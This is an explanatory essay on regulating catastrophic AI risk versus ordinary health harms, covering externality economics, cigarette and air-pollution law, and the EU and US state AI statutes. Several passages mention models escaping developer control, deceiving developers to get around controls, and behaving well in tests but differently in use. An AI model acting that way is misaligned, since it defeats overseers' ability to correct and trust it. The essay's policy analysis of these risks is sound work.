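# Principles for treating catastrophic technological risks differently from ordinary market harms

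## Market harms, catastrophic risks and the question of consistency

Most of the harm that products do to human health is spread across many separate cases, such as a smoker's lung cancer or a heart attack linked to traffic pollution. Governments count these deaths, tax or restrict the products to some degree, and tolerate a large toll every year. They worry about a few other technologies because a single accident or misuse could kill very many people at once. Nuclear power has long had this reputation, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has acquired it more recently. Economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the chance of a catastrophe justifies rules that few people would apply to cigarettes or exhaust fumes and, if so, on what principle.

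The question is most awkward for people who trust markets. If someone opposes a tax on sugary drinks and most product rules but wants the state to control the development of advanced AI, a critic can fairly ask why she trusts the government in that case. The critic could also challenge a health regulator who tolerates hundreds of thousands of smoking deaths a year but worries about an AI disaster that has never happened. Ball (2026) takes a position like the first in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, rejecting nearly all AI regulation but making an exception for catastrophic risks. Whether such a position is inconsistent depends on the reason for objecting to ordinary regulation, which takes a little economics to explain.

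### Harm to other people

An externality is a cost that a transaction imposes on people outside it, so the price does not reflect it. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou described a person who provides a paid service and incidentally harms others, who cannot enforce compensation. One of his examples was factory smoke in large towns, which "inflicts a heavy uncharged loss on the community" (quoted in *Anatomy of Market Failure I*).

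Suppose a factory earns its owner $10 million a year, and its smoke does $15 million of damage a year to the neighbours. The owner keeps it running because he does not bear the cost of the damage, even though he and the neighbours together are $5 million a year worse off. A filter costing $4 million a year would stop the smoke and still leave a gain of $6 million, but the owner has no financial reason to buy one.

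There are four usual remedies. The state can tax the smoke at a rate that matches the damage, and the owner buys the filter to avoid a $15 million bill. It can make him liable for the neighbours' losses, and he buys the filter because he expects to pay $15 million in court otherwise. A regulator can require the filter or cap the smoke. Or the parties can bargain, in which case the filter is installed whoever holds the legal right, but the right determines who pays for it. If the owner has a right to pollute, the neighbours gain by paying him any sum between $4 million and $15 million to install the filter. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the owner installs it at his own expense, since that is cheaper than buying their permission to pollute.

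Ronald Coase (1960) derived that last result in *The Problem of Social Cost* using the example of a cattle-raiser and a neighbouring farmer. A third steer in the herd destroys $3 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays the farmer $3 if he keeps the steer. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means giving up that money. The steer costs him $3 under both laws, so the herd ends up the same size.

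Coase concluded that this kind of harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours from smoke harms the factory. Somebody has to decide which harm to allow. An introduction to his work from Essential Scholars (2023) traces his disagreement with Pigou to rights: Pigou implicitly assumed that the neighbours had a right to be free of the smoke, while Coase thought it was often unclear who held the right.

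Coase's result assumes that bargaining is free, which he called very unrealistic. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. For harms that reach a vast number of people, such as smoke over a city, he listed direct government regulation as one alternative, but noted that a government doesn't face the competition that keeps a firm's costs in check. The best remedy also depends on how the harm spreads. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor who wants people to be able to sue AI developers over near-disasters, says that lawsuits work well for concentrated harms such as car crashes. He says a tax may work better for pollution from cars, because each driver hurts a great many people very slightly.

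So a defender of markets can support correcting externalities. Pigou expected that "certain specific acts of interference" would raise national income where private and social gains diverged. AI fits this pattern, at least in theory. Weil starts from the premise that an AI company sells its product to a customer and imposes a risk on third parties that the price does not reflect. Noam Kolt, in the *Washington University Law Review* (2024), adds that developers race one another for performance and do not bear the cost of diffuse harm to society. He was writing about the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, but his point about incentives does not depend on how capable the systems are.

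The standard economics of externalities supports making people bear the costs they cause, but it does not by itself justify prohibition. If the factory did only $6 million of damage and no filter existed, the best outcome would be for it to keep running, whoever bore the cost. The case for stopping a technology, or for delaying it until its makers have shown that it is safe, requires either very large estimates of damage or a further argument.

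### Harm to oneself

Sugar and tobacco raise a different difficulty, because much of the harm falls on the buyer. Costs that buyers impose on their later selves through ignorance, habit or addiction are called internalities, by analogy with externalities. Rasmusen (2012) explains that the theory treats one person at different times as several selves who can help or harm each other.

Jonathan Gruber, an economist at MIT, argued in the magazine Regulation (2002) for taxing internalities, the costs people impose on themselves. On the older view, smokers weigh the pleasure against the risk, including the risk of addiction, and the government should consider only the costs to others. Most estimates put those costs at about 40 cents a pack or less, partly because smokers die around six years early and so collect less in pensions. Estimates for second-hand smoke ran from nothing to 70 cents or more,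 but many economists left most of that out because it falls on the smoker's own family. Gruber and his co-author Botond Koszegi put the cost to the smoker far higher, at $35 a pack for the shortened life alone.

The $35 is other people's business only if smokers are making a mistake, and Gruber had evidence that many are. Of the high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would have stopped within five years, but only 31 per cent did. Eight in ten American smokers said they wanted to quit. He explained this by a conflict over time, in which smokers always prefer to quit tomorrow and so keep putting it off. A tax helps them act on their long-term preference. Even a mild conflict of this kind justified a tax of $1 to $2 a pack on top of any external cost, and a stronger one justified $5 to $10. In a separate study, Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that smokers in the United States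 and Canada reported greater well-being when cigarette taxes rose, which is hard to reconcile with the older view, though Gruber granted that the test was not ideal.

Thomas Firey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, replied in the same issue with three objections. The future self may never exist, since the smoker could die in a car crash next year. The future self may also judge poorly. By the time he wrote, Firey wished he had put his student beer money into index funds, but he doubted that a youth spent reading the investment pages would have been better. Finally, he argued that even a wiser future self has no right to dictate to the present one. Survey data could in principle settle how many smokers regret their habit, but not this last objection, which concerns who has the right to decide.

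That objection does not apply to rules on factory smoke. It concerns whether the state may overrule people's choices about their own lives, which is at issue only when the harm falls on the buyer. When the harm falls on a third party, the remaining questions are who holds the right and which remedy costs least. Someone who opposes the sugar tax for Firey's reason can therefore support control of AI without contradicting herself.

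The reply is good but limited, because polluted air is also an externality. If she is content with light rules on exhaust fumes but wants heavy ones for AI, the distinction between harming oneself and harming others does not explain the difference.

### Catastrophe, the price of a life and unknown odds

A catastrophic risk is a chance of one event, or one linked chain of events, that kills very many people or does more damage than any firm could pay for. An existential risk is the extreme case, a chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Ball instead distinguishes the terms by cause, using "catastrophic" for disasters that people bring about by misusing AI and "existential" for an AI that itself sets out to kill or enslave humanity. If the terms are defined by scale, a disaster in which people misused AI and wiped out humanity would also be existential.

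A large death toll is not enough to make a harm a catastrophe. In *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) decline to call the 400,000 American deaths that smoking caused each year a catastrophe, because the figure adds up isolated risks. A natural disaster that killed as many people would be a monumental catastrophe. Smoking is in this sense an ordinary market harm, meaning a harm from products or production that is spread over many separate cases, recurs and can be counted.

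To compare such dangers with the cost of preventing them, regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would together pay, per death avoided, for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people each face a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, one death is expected on average. If each would pay $90 to eliminate the risk, the value of a statistical life is $9 million, about the figure Viscusi and Zeckhauser give. Economists often infer this value from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. It is not a price at which anyone would agree to die, and it may not be meaningful when a risk threatens everyone at once.

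The calculation also needs a probability. Smoking has decades of death records to draw on, but rare disasters offer little or no experience, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out, and some of the dangers come from new technologies. Economists speak of risk when they can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and of Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, when they know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them.

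### More regulation, or a different rule

People who want AI controlled often conflate two claims: that AI deserves more regulation than other products because its expected harm is greater, and that it deserves a different rule.

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all the possibilities. On AXRP, Weil imagines an AI system that could kill a million people, with a probability of one in 10,000, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of one in a million. The first possibility contributes 100 expected deaths and the second, with eight billion people alive, contributes 8,000. At $9 million each, the 8,100 expected deaths come to about $73 billion. A regulator who goes by expected harm would accept the same maximum cost to prevent this risk as to prevent the harm from a product that is practically certain to kill 8,100 people, one at a time.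 By the same rule, she would regulate the AI system far more heavily than a product expected to kill fifty people.

Special treatment means a rule that is stricter, earlier or of a different kind than the expected harm alone would justify. A regulator treats AI specially if she would spend $200 billion to remove the danger in Weil's example but only $73 billion on the product, or if she would act against AI on evidence she would consider too weak elsewhere. She also does so if she bans the release of a system until its maker proves it safe, when the expected harm justifies at most a tax.

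Viscusi and Zeckhauser keep the single rule that risks should be reduced until a further reduction would cost as much as it is worth. They vary only the tools, such as liability, insurance, taxes and regulation. They think a ban would often be undesirable even where it could remove a source of catastrophe. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues for precautions against the worst case, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and because politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Those are reasons to apply the ordinary rule properly. Only his appeal to uncertainty, where there are no probabilities from which to calculate an expected value, clearly calls for another rule.

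For the defender of markets a great deal hangs on this. If her case for controlling AI is only that the expected harm is large, she needs no exception to her principles, but she has also argued for stricter control of polluted air wherever the expected deaths there are as many. If she wants something for AI that she would refuse for polluted air with the same expected toll, she needs a principle. There are five main candidates:

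- Size: a great many deaths in one event, or the end of humanity, may be worse than the same rule of addition implies.
- Inability to pay: a firm whose assets and insurance fall short of the damage has too little reason to prevent it.
- Lack of consent: smokers choose their risk, and the people whom a reactor or an AI system endangers mostly do not.
- Irreversibility: nobody can correct a mistake after a loss that is permanent.
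- Unknown probability: where nobody can state the odds, nobody can work out the expected harm.

### Four test cases

A principle that sounds right for AI may also cover exhaust fumes, or leave out nuclear reactors, so it helps to test each principle on the same examples.

| Case | Who bears most of the harm | How the deaths come | What there is to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | The smoker | One at a time, every year | Long death records |
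| Fine-particle air pollution | Everyone who breathes the air | One at a time, every year | Statistical studies of large populations |
| Nuclear power stations | People near or downwind of an accident | Mostly through rare accidents | A few serious accidents |
| Advanced AI | Users in some cases, third parties in the worst | In the feared case, all at once | No catastrophe so far; tests, lesser incidents and argument |

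Fine particles are specks of soot and other matter from engines, power plants and fires, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. They share features with both ordinary market harms and catastrophic risks. The deaths they cause are as regular and countable as those from smoking, but the victims did not buy anything and cannot easily avoid the air, though drivers breathe some of what they emit.

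Nuclear power is the nearest thing to a precedent for AI, because it has had at least one undoubted catastrophe, at Chernobyl in 1986, and governments have kept it under special control for decades. The comparison is loose, since a reactor stays in one place and does one job, while people attribute dangers to AI that range from cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants, which Ball fears, to the extinction in Weil's example, which Ball doubts.

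## How regulators treat health harms and how they treat AI

Governments regulate even ordinary health harms differently. Tobacco kills up to half of the smokers who never quit, but any petrol station can sell it. A new headache pill cannot be sold until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Because there is no single standard of health protection, AI law has to be compared with each regulatory regime separately.

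### Cigarettes, fine particles and medicines

Smoking kills nearly half a million Americans a year, according to the US Surgeon General's 2024 report, and the World Health Organization (WHO) puts tobacco's worldwide toll at more than seven million. The federal government taxes a pack at $1.01, a rate Congress last raised in 2009, and the states add about $2 on average. The total is well above most estimates of what smokers cost other people, but below the tax Gruber derived for smokers with a strong tendency to put off quitting. Packs carry warnings, and since 2019 shops may not sell them to anyone under 21. The 2009 statute that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco forbids the agency to ban cigarettes outright. The same statute requires companies to apply for permission before selling a new tobacco product, so possible replacements for the old brands must wait for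 approval while those brands stay on the market.

The law on fine particles is stricter on paper. The WHO attributes 4.2 million early deaths in 2019 to outdoor air pollution, mostly through these particles. In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost when it sets them. The law therefore already departs from weighing expected harm against cost, even for a harm that kills people one at a time. In February 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 9, which is still above the 5 that the WHO recommends.

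Although the EPA may not base the limit on cost, it has long published estimates of the costs and benefits of its rules. For the 2024 limit, it expected up to 4,500 fewer early deaths in 2032 and net benefits of up to $46 billion. That is roughly $10 million per death avoided, close to Viscusi and Zeckhauser's value of a statistical life.

In November 2025 the agency turned against the limit and asked a federal appeals court to strike it down. In January 2026, in its economic analysis for a rule on gas turbines, it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain, but it still priced the costs to industry. Such an analysis can list the tonnes of pollution avoided, but the lives saved add nothing to the dollar total. These health estimates are uncertain, but much less so than estimates of harm from AI.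 If estimates based on decades of population studies are too uncertain to price, no estimate of an AI catastrophe will qualify, and a regulator who counts unpriced harms as zero would never act to prevent one.

Medicines face the strictest rule of the three, and it followed a disaster of modest size. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, killing more than 100 people in 15 states. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that a new drug works.

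How strictly a product is regulated does not track how many people it kills, probably in part because of timing. Tens of millions of Americans already smoked when the evidence against smoking became conclusive, whereas a drug under review has no customers yet.

### What the AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Makers must test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission can fine a maker up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or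 €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw the model. The Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities, its reach and its foreseeable effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, without setting a threshold for the number of deaths.

The United States has no such federal statute, but three states have passed their own. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test their models for catastrophic risk and what they do about the results. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments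 with each new model, and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Any developer covered by the law must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The company largely decides what goes into the framework. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A fine cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

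New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to rewrite their bill using California's law as the base. The new version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is tougher than California's law in places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations cost up to $3 million each. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and help pay for it, and the office can add reporting rules. Legislators dropped the outside audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

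Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the company publishes the report with redactions. The audit covers whether the developer has met the law's requirements, chiefly that it follow its own framework. Illinois does not judge whether the models themselves are good or bad. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to securities regulation, where a company must describe itself truthfully and investors decide whether to buy.

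On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported that day. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026) reported on the dispute over whether federal law should override state laws in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's two sponsors released an outline on 19 November that would let stricter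 state laws stand. At the debate Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed dividing regulation by type of harm. States would keep responsibility for fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online, and the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His reason for treating catastrophic risks separately is jurisdictional, so it helps decide who should regulate them but not how strictly.

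### More than 50 people in a single incident

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. They define it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying property worth over $1 billion, with the harm "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

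The figure of 50 is low and looks arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100. At $9 million a life, 50 deaths come to $450 million, less than half the property threshold. Smoking kills about that many Americans every hour, but it would not meet the definition even if the same test applied to tobacco, because even a whole year of smoking does not count as an incident.

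The condition also produces strange results within AI. If a medical chatbot's bad advice killed 5,000 people a year, each in a separate conversation, it would not be a catastrophic risk under these statutes, but a model that might help someone gas 51 people at a concert would be, even though that attack would kill about a hundredth as many people.

"Incident" seems to refer to the cause, not to the timing of the deaths. If a model helped someone make and release a virus, the victims would die over months, but all the deaths would result from one release. The poisonous medicine of 1937 is a harder case. The statutes do not define "incident", so a court could treat the faulty recipe as one incident or each bottle as a separate one. The statutes also limit which types of incident count. If a hospital's dosing software runs on a frontier model and mistakenly gives 60 patients a fatal overdose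 one night, that is a single incident with enough deaths. But a mistake is probably not murder or assault, and nothing has escaped anyone's control.

One reasonable defence of the condition is that recurring harms give warning. After the chatbot's first hundred victims, families could sue and a regulator would have figures to act on, while an engineered epidemic might give no warning at all. The strength of this defence depends on whether governments act on the figures. Tobacco companies were already meeting to discuss the scientific findings against cigarettes in 1953, and smoking still kills on a large scale. The European definition has no such condition, so a law about dangerous AI can do without one.

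The states do require developers to report smaller events, including a loss of control that injures a single person. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

### The regimes compared

| | Cigarettes | Fine particles | New medicines | AI models, EU | AI models, US states |
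|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule bites | At each sale | While the source pollutes | Before the first sale | Once training passes the threshold | At release, then at regular intervals |
| Who must prove what | Government must justify new restrictions | EPA must show what level protects health | Maker must prove safety and effect | Maker must show that it has assessed and reduced the risks | Developer must show that it follows its own framework |
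| Instrument | Tax, warnings, age limit | Limit on concentration in the air | Veto | Duties, fines, power to withdraw | Disclosure, incident reports, fines; audits in Illinois |
| Who is protected | Mainly the buyer | Everyone who breathes the air | The patient | The public, including its rights | The public, against large incidents |
| Harm that triggers it | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum; size and reach of the model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident |

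American AI law applies before any catastrophe has happened, but it requires little of developers. Medicine law also applies before harm occurs, even to a pill that a few hundred people will take, so the early timing is not special treatment. California requires a developer to describe honestly how it looked for danger and to keep its promises, but not to prove that its model is safe. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the largest fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

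Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, defended it in the Daily Herald by comparing AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which government neither banned nor left alone. The comparison makes the bill seem stronger than it is, because aviation regulators must inspect and certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and SB 315 has no equivalent requirement.

Rules this light may need no special principle. Suppose the frameworks, reports and audits cost the industry $90 million a year. If a life is valued at $9 million, they are worth the cost if they prevent ten expected deaths a year. They would do that by cutting the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 100,000. Nobody can show that they cut the risk by that much, but a regulator who goes by expected harm could still decide to try them. The defender of markets needs a principle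 once she asks for a licence or a ban. She also needs one if she wants the rules to cover only harm from a single incident, because the 5,000 deaths from the chatbot count in full towards expected harm.

### Why approval before sale fits medicines better than AI models

Requiring AI developers to prove safety before release would copy drug law. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, proposed an "FDA-like regulatory regime" to Congress in 2023, and others have proposed similar regimes. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask what such a regime needs to work.

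Under approval regulation, the regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The testing and the approval decision reinforce each other. Because the regulator sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, the firm tests more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator wants. The arrangement also disciplines rich companies. A drug company makes more from its newest products than from its old ones, so it needs a good reputation with the agency that will decide whether to approve its next drug.

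Much of what makes this work in medicine is particular to drugs. A drug is an identifiable molecule, the same in the trial as in the pharmacy, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. Regulators know most of what could go wrong and where to look for it. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have established ways to measure the damage and estimate its odds. Trials are hard to hide because firms register them with the agency, and clinics and outside statisticians take part. Drugs are also hard to sell secretly, since health insurers pay only for listed products.

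An AI model is much less stable than a drug. Its developer or a customer can train it further or build it into other software, and either step may change how dangerous it is. A regulator would have to decide which changes make a new product. Approvals would soon cover only versions no longer in use if the regulator counted too few changes, and companies would be unable to comply if it counted too many.

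The tests for AI are also weaker. Some possible harms have no known probability, and there are others that no one has thought of. Testers who attack a model to expose its flaws tend to look for the failures they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this testing with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also cite researchers who worry that training may teach advanced models to behave well during tests and differently in use.

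AI may also need approval at an earlier stage than drugs do. A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone while it sits on a shelf, but an unreleased model can do harm if someone steals it, so approval at the point of sale may come too late. The regulator might have to license training, before there is a model to test.

Even medical regulation falls short of its own standards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research.

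They leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the firms supplying it may be able to detect the work, and if costs keep the number of developers small, a regulator can watch them all. Since they wrote, the state laws have added some of what was missing, such as a register of large developers in New York and outside auditors in Illinois, but not a test that measures the risk. Until there is one, a regulator would have little to base her decision on, even if the danger were grave enough to justify a veto.

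### Fewer rules than a taco cart

Lionel Levine, who teaches and researches AI safety, compared the regulation of AI with that of street food in the Times Union's *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025). A vendor needs a licence, a food safety course and a health department inspection before selling tacos on a New York pavement, but a company with enough money and talent could train a powerful AI model "without even writing a safety plan".

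California now requires the largest AI companies to publish a plan, and New York and Illinois will too. Counting the rules for food stalls and AI companies is a poor way to compare protection. A food inspector knows what makes people ill and how to check for it, but no one can yet inspect a frontier model that way. Food law is also looser than this comparison suggests. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the work with Ezell, notes that the FDA largely inspects food and does not generally approve it before sale. A vendor needs a licence but can add a new taco to the menu without approval.

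A narrower version of Levine's complaint still holds. A health department can close a dirty stall, but none of the three state laws has a procedure for keeping a model off the market because it is too dangerous. New York can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not registering, but registration does not test whether a model is safe.

The new laws also do not address the danger that worried Levine most, "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over so many decisions to algorithms they do not understand that they lose control of their future. This would happen through many separate choices, most of them convenient and legal. A developer could meet every duty in SB 53 without considering it, since it does not arise from a single incident.

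### Extinction as a distraction

The other complaint is that governments worry too much about catastrophe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, starts with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They called for more research instead of denying the evidence, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse by playing up a future disaster, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers of AI systems can control them. He adds that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers.

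Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in the development of new language models, but none of them paused. By September, the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules. Months later, in Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. These events fit his theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that some executives were frightened and competed anyway. He only guesses at how the strategy came about.

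The tobacco comparison has a weakness too. The companies' call for more research was dishonest because good evidence already showed that cigarettes kill. Whether the warnings about AI are dishonest also depends on the evidence, and the motives of the people giving them cannot settle it. If the warnings were only a way to avoid regulation, one would expect the industry to welcome laws limited to catastrophe. Yet Route Fifty reports that California softened SB 53 at the urging of AI developers. Kayser-Bril could answer that the developers got the law they wanted, since it largely requires what the major ones already did voluntarily.

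A milder version of the complaint is that attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms, whatever the motives behind it. The evidence for this is mixed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 leaves out bias, misinformation and privacy. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, while the duties for models with systemic risk were already in force. But the amendment that postponed those rules also banned AI-generated intimate imagery, and New York passed rules on chatbots and synthetic media in the same year it passed the RAISE Act.

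Colorado is the clearest case of a retreat from regulating AI's present harms. Its 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by automated systems, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the civil liberties group EPIC as saying that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both openly challenged the old law in court, without needing to divert attention to extinction risk.

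## Whether a catastrophe is only a very large ordinary harm

Judging whether governments worry too much or too little about catastrophe requires a way to compare it with present harms. The simplest is to weigh the expected harm of each against the cost of preventing it. On this approach, an AI disaster differs from lung cancer only in the size of those two quantities. Richard Posner, an American judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, applied it to asteroids, bioterrorism, climate change and several new technologies in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004).

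### The case for a single scale

Suppose a technology has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, so it ranks well below a product that reliably kills 1,000 people a year. If a regulator values a life at $9 million, it could justify spending up to $9 billion a year to eliminate the harm from the product, but only $900 million a year to eliminate the danger from the technology. Over a century, the product would kill 100,000 people, while the technology would probably kill nobody, since the chance of the disaster happening in that time is about 1 per cent.

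Many people find this ranking wrong. The best argument for the ranking looks at the risk to each person. Suppose both dangers threaten all 100 million people in a country equally. Each person's yearly chance of death is one in 100,000 from the product and one in a million from the technology. If the government can afford to remove only one danger, everyone is safer if it removes the product. Removing the technology instead, only to avoid many deaths happening at once, would leave every citizen more likely to die.

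Measuring catastrophes on the same scale as ordinary harms does not justify neglecting them. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, defends using a single scale partly because American agencies have given catastrophic risks too little attention. When he wrote, no agency had tried, in a public regulatory assessment, to calculate the value of preventing a bioterrorist attack or of regulating hostile AI.

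The scale can also show how likely extinction would have to be to match a familiar harm. The WHO estimates that outdoor air pollution causes 4.2 million early deaths a year, or about one person in 1,900. An AI system with a one-in-1,900 chance each year of killing everyone alive would have the same expected toll. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected toll of polluted air would be about five times that of AI, and if it were one in 200, AI's would be nearly ten times that of polluted air. Counting years of life instead of deaths would increase AI's toll relative to that of polluted air, because polluted air kills mostly older people and extinction would also kill the young.

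These figures rank harms, but to choose between rules, a regulator also needs to know how much each rule reduces the harm and what it costs. Both are known for a filter that removes soot. If nobody knows how to make AI safer, even a very large expected harm does not justify an expensive rule that would not reduce it.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Comparing expected values is problematic when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous, even if the expected loss is finite. Phillips-Robins compares an air pollution programme that will very probably save a few thousand lives with research that has a tiny chance of preventing terrorists from causing human extinction. If the value of averting extinction is high enough, the comparison favours the research at almost any probability above zero.

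Posner used the example of a particle accelerator. Some scientists had suggested that a collision might create a "strangelet", an arrangement of quarks that could collapse the Earth into an extremely dense ball. According to Phillips-Robins, Posner estimated the cost of extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion, or less than $100,000 for each person alive in 2004. If the chance of a strangelet were one in ten million a year, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, and a good physics programme might be worth that. If each life were valued at $9 million, the expected loss would be nearly $6 billion a year, which could be enough to close most accelerators even though nobody had observed a strangelet destroy anything.

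Phillips-Robins shows why it is awkward for a regulator to ignore probabilities below some level. A policy with a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than one that saves a single life for certain. A policy with a slightly lower chance of saving many more lives seems better still. Repeating this step often enough leads to a policy that will almost certainly achieve nothing but has a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people. Anyone who rejects that policy has to say which step was not an improvement, and no step looks like the right one to choose.

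His practical answer is that regulators should be more sceptical of larger claimed benefits. A claim that a programme will save ten lives is believable, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the estimate. The more uncertain the estimate, the more weight a regulator should give to the results of similar past programmes. On some models of how to revise beliefs, the expected value of a policy even falls as the claimed benefit grows. He therefore wants agencies to give a plausible argument in words as well as a calculation.

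This is a sensible way to treat a one-in-a-billion risk from strangelets. It gives much less reason to dismiss the danger from AI, because many people who fear AI put the chance of disaster at several per cent. They may be badly wrong, but their conclusion does not depend on multiplying a vast loss by a tiny probability.

### The 2023 revision of Circular A-4

Phillips-Robins wanted to add this approach to Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on analysing their major rules. His amendment directed agencies to apply quantified cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic and existential risks, and rejected the precautionary principle. When OMB began to revise the circular, LawAI (2023), a legal research institute, asked it to extend the analysis to such risks, including those far in the future.

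OMB's *Draft Circular A-4* (2023) dealt with catastrophe only briefly. It suggested "break-even" analysis for cases in which an agency can estimate the damage from a catastrophic event but not how much a rule would reduce its probability. The agency calculates how large a reduction would make the rule worth its cost. The earlier estimate of how much the state AI laws would have to reduce the risk used this method. Posner had proposed a similar calculation in reverse, which divides what a government spends against a catastrophe by the size of the loss to find the probability at which the spending makes sense. A government that spends $6 million a year to avert a $600 trillion loss is acting as though the money removes a one-in-100-million chance of that loss.

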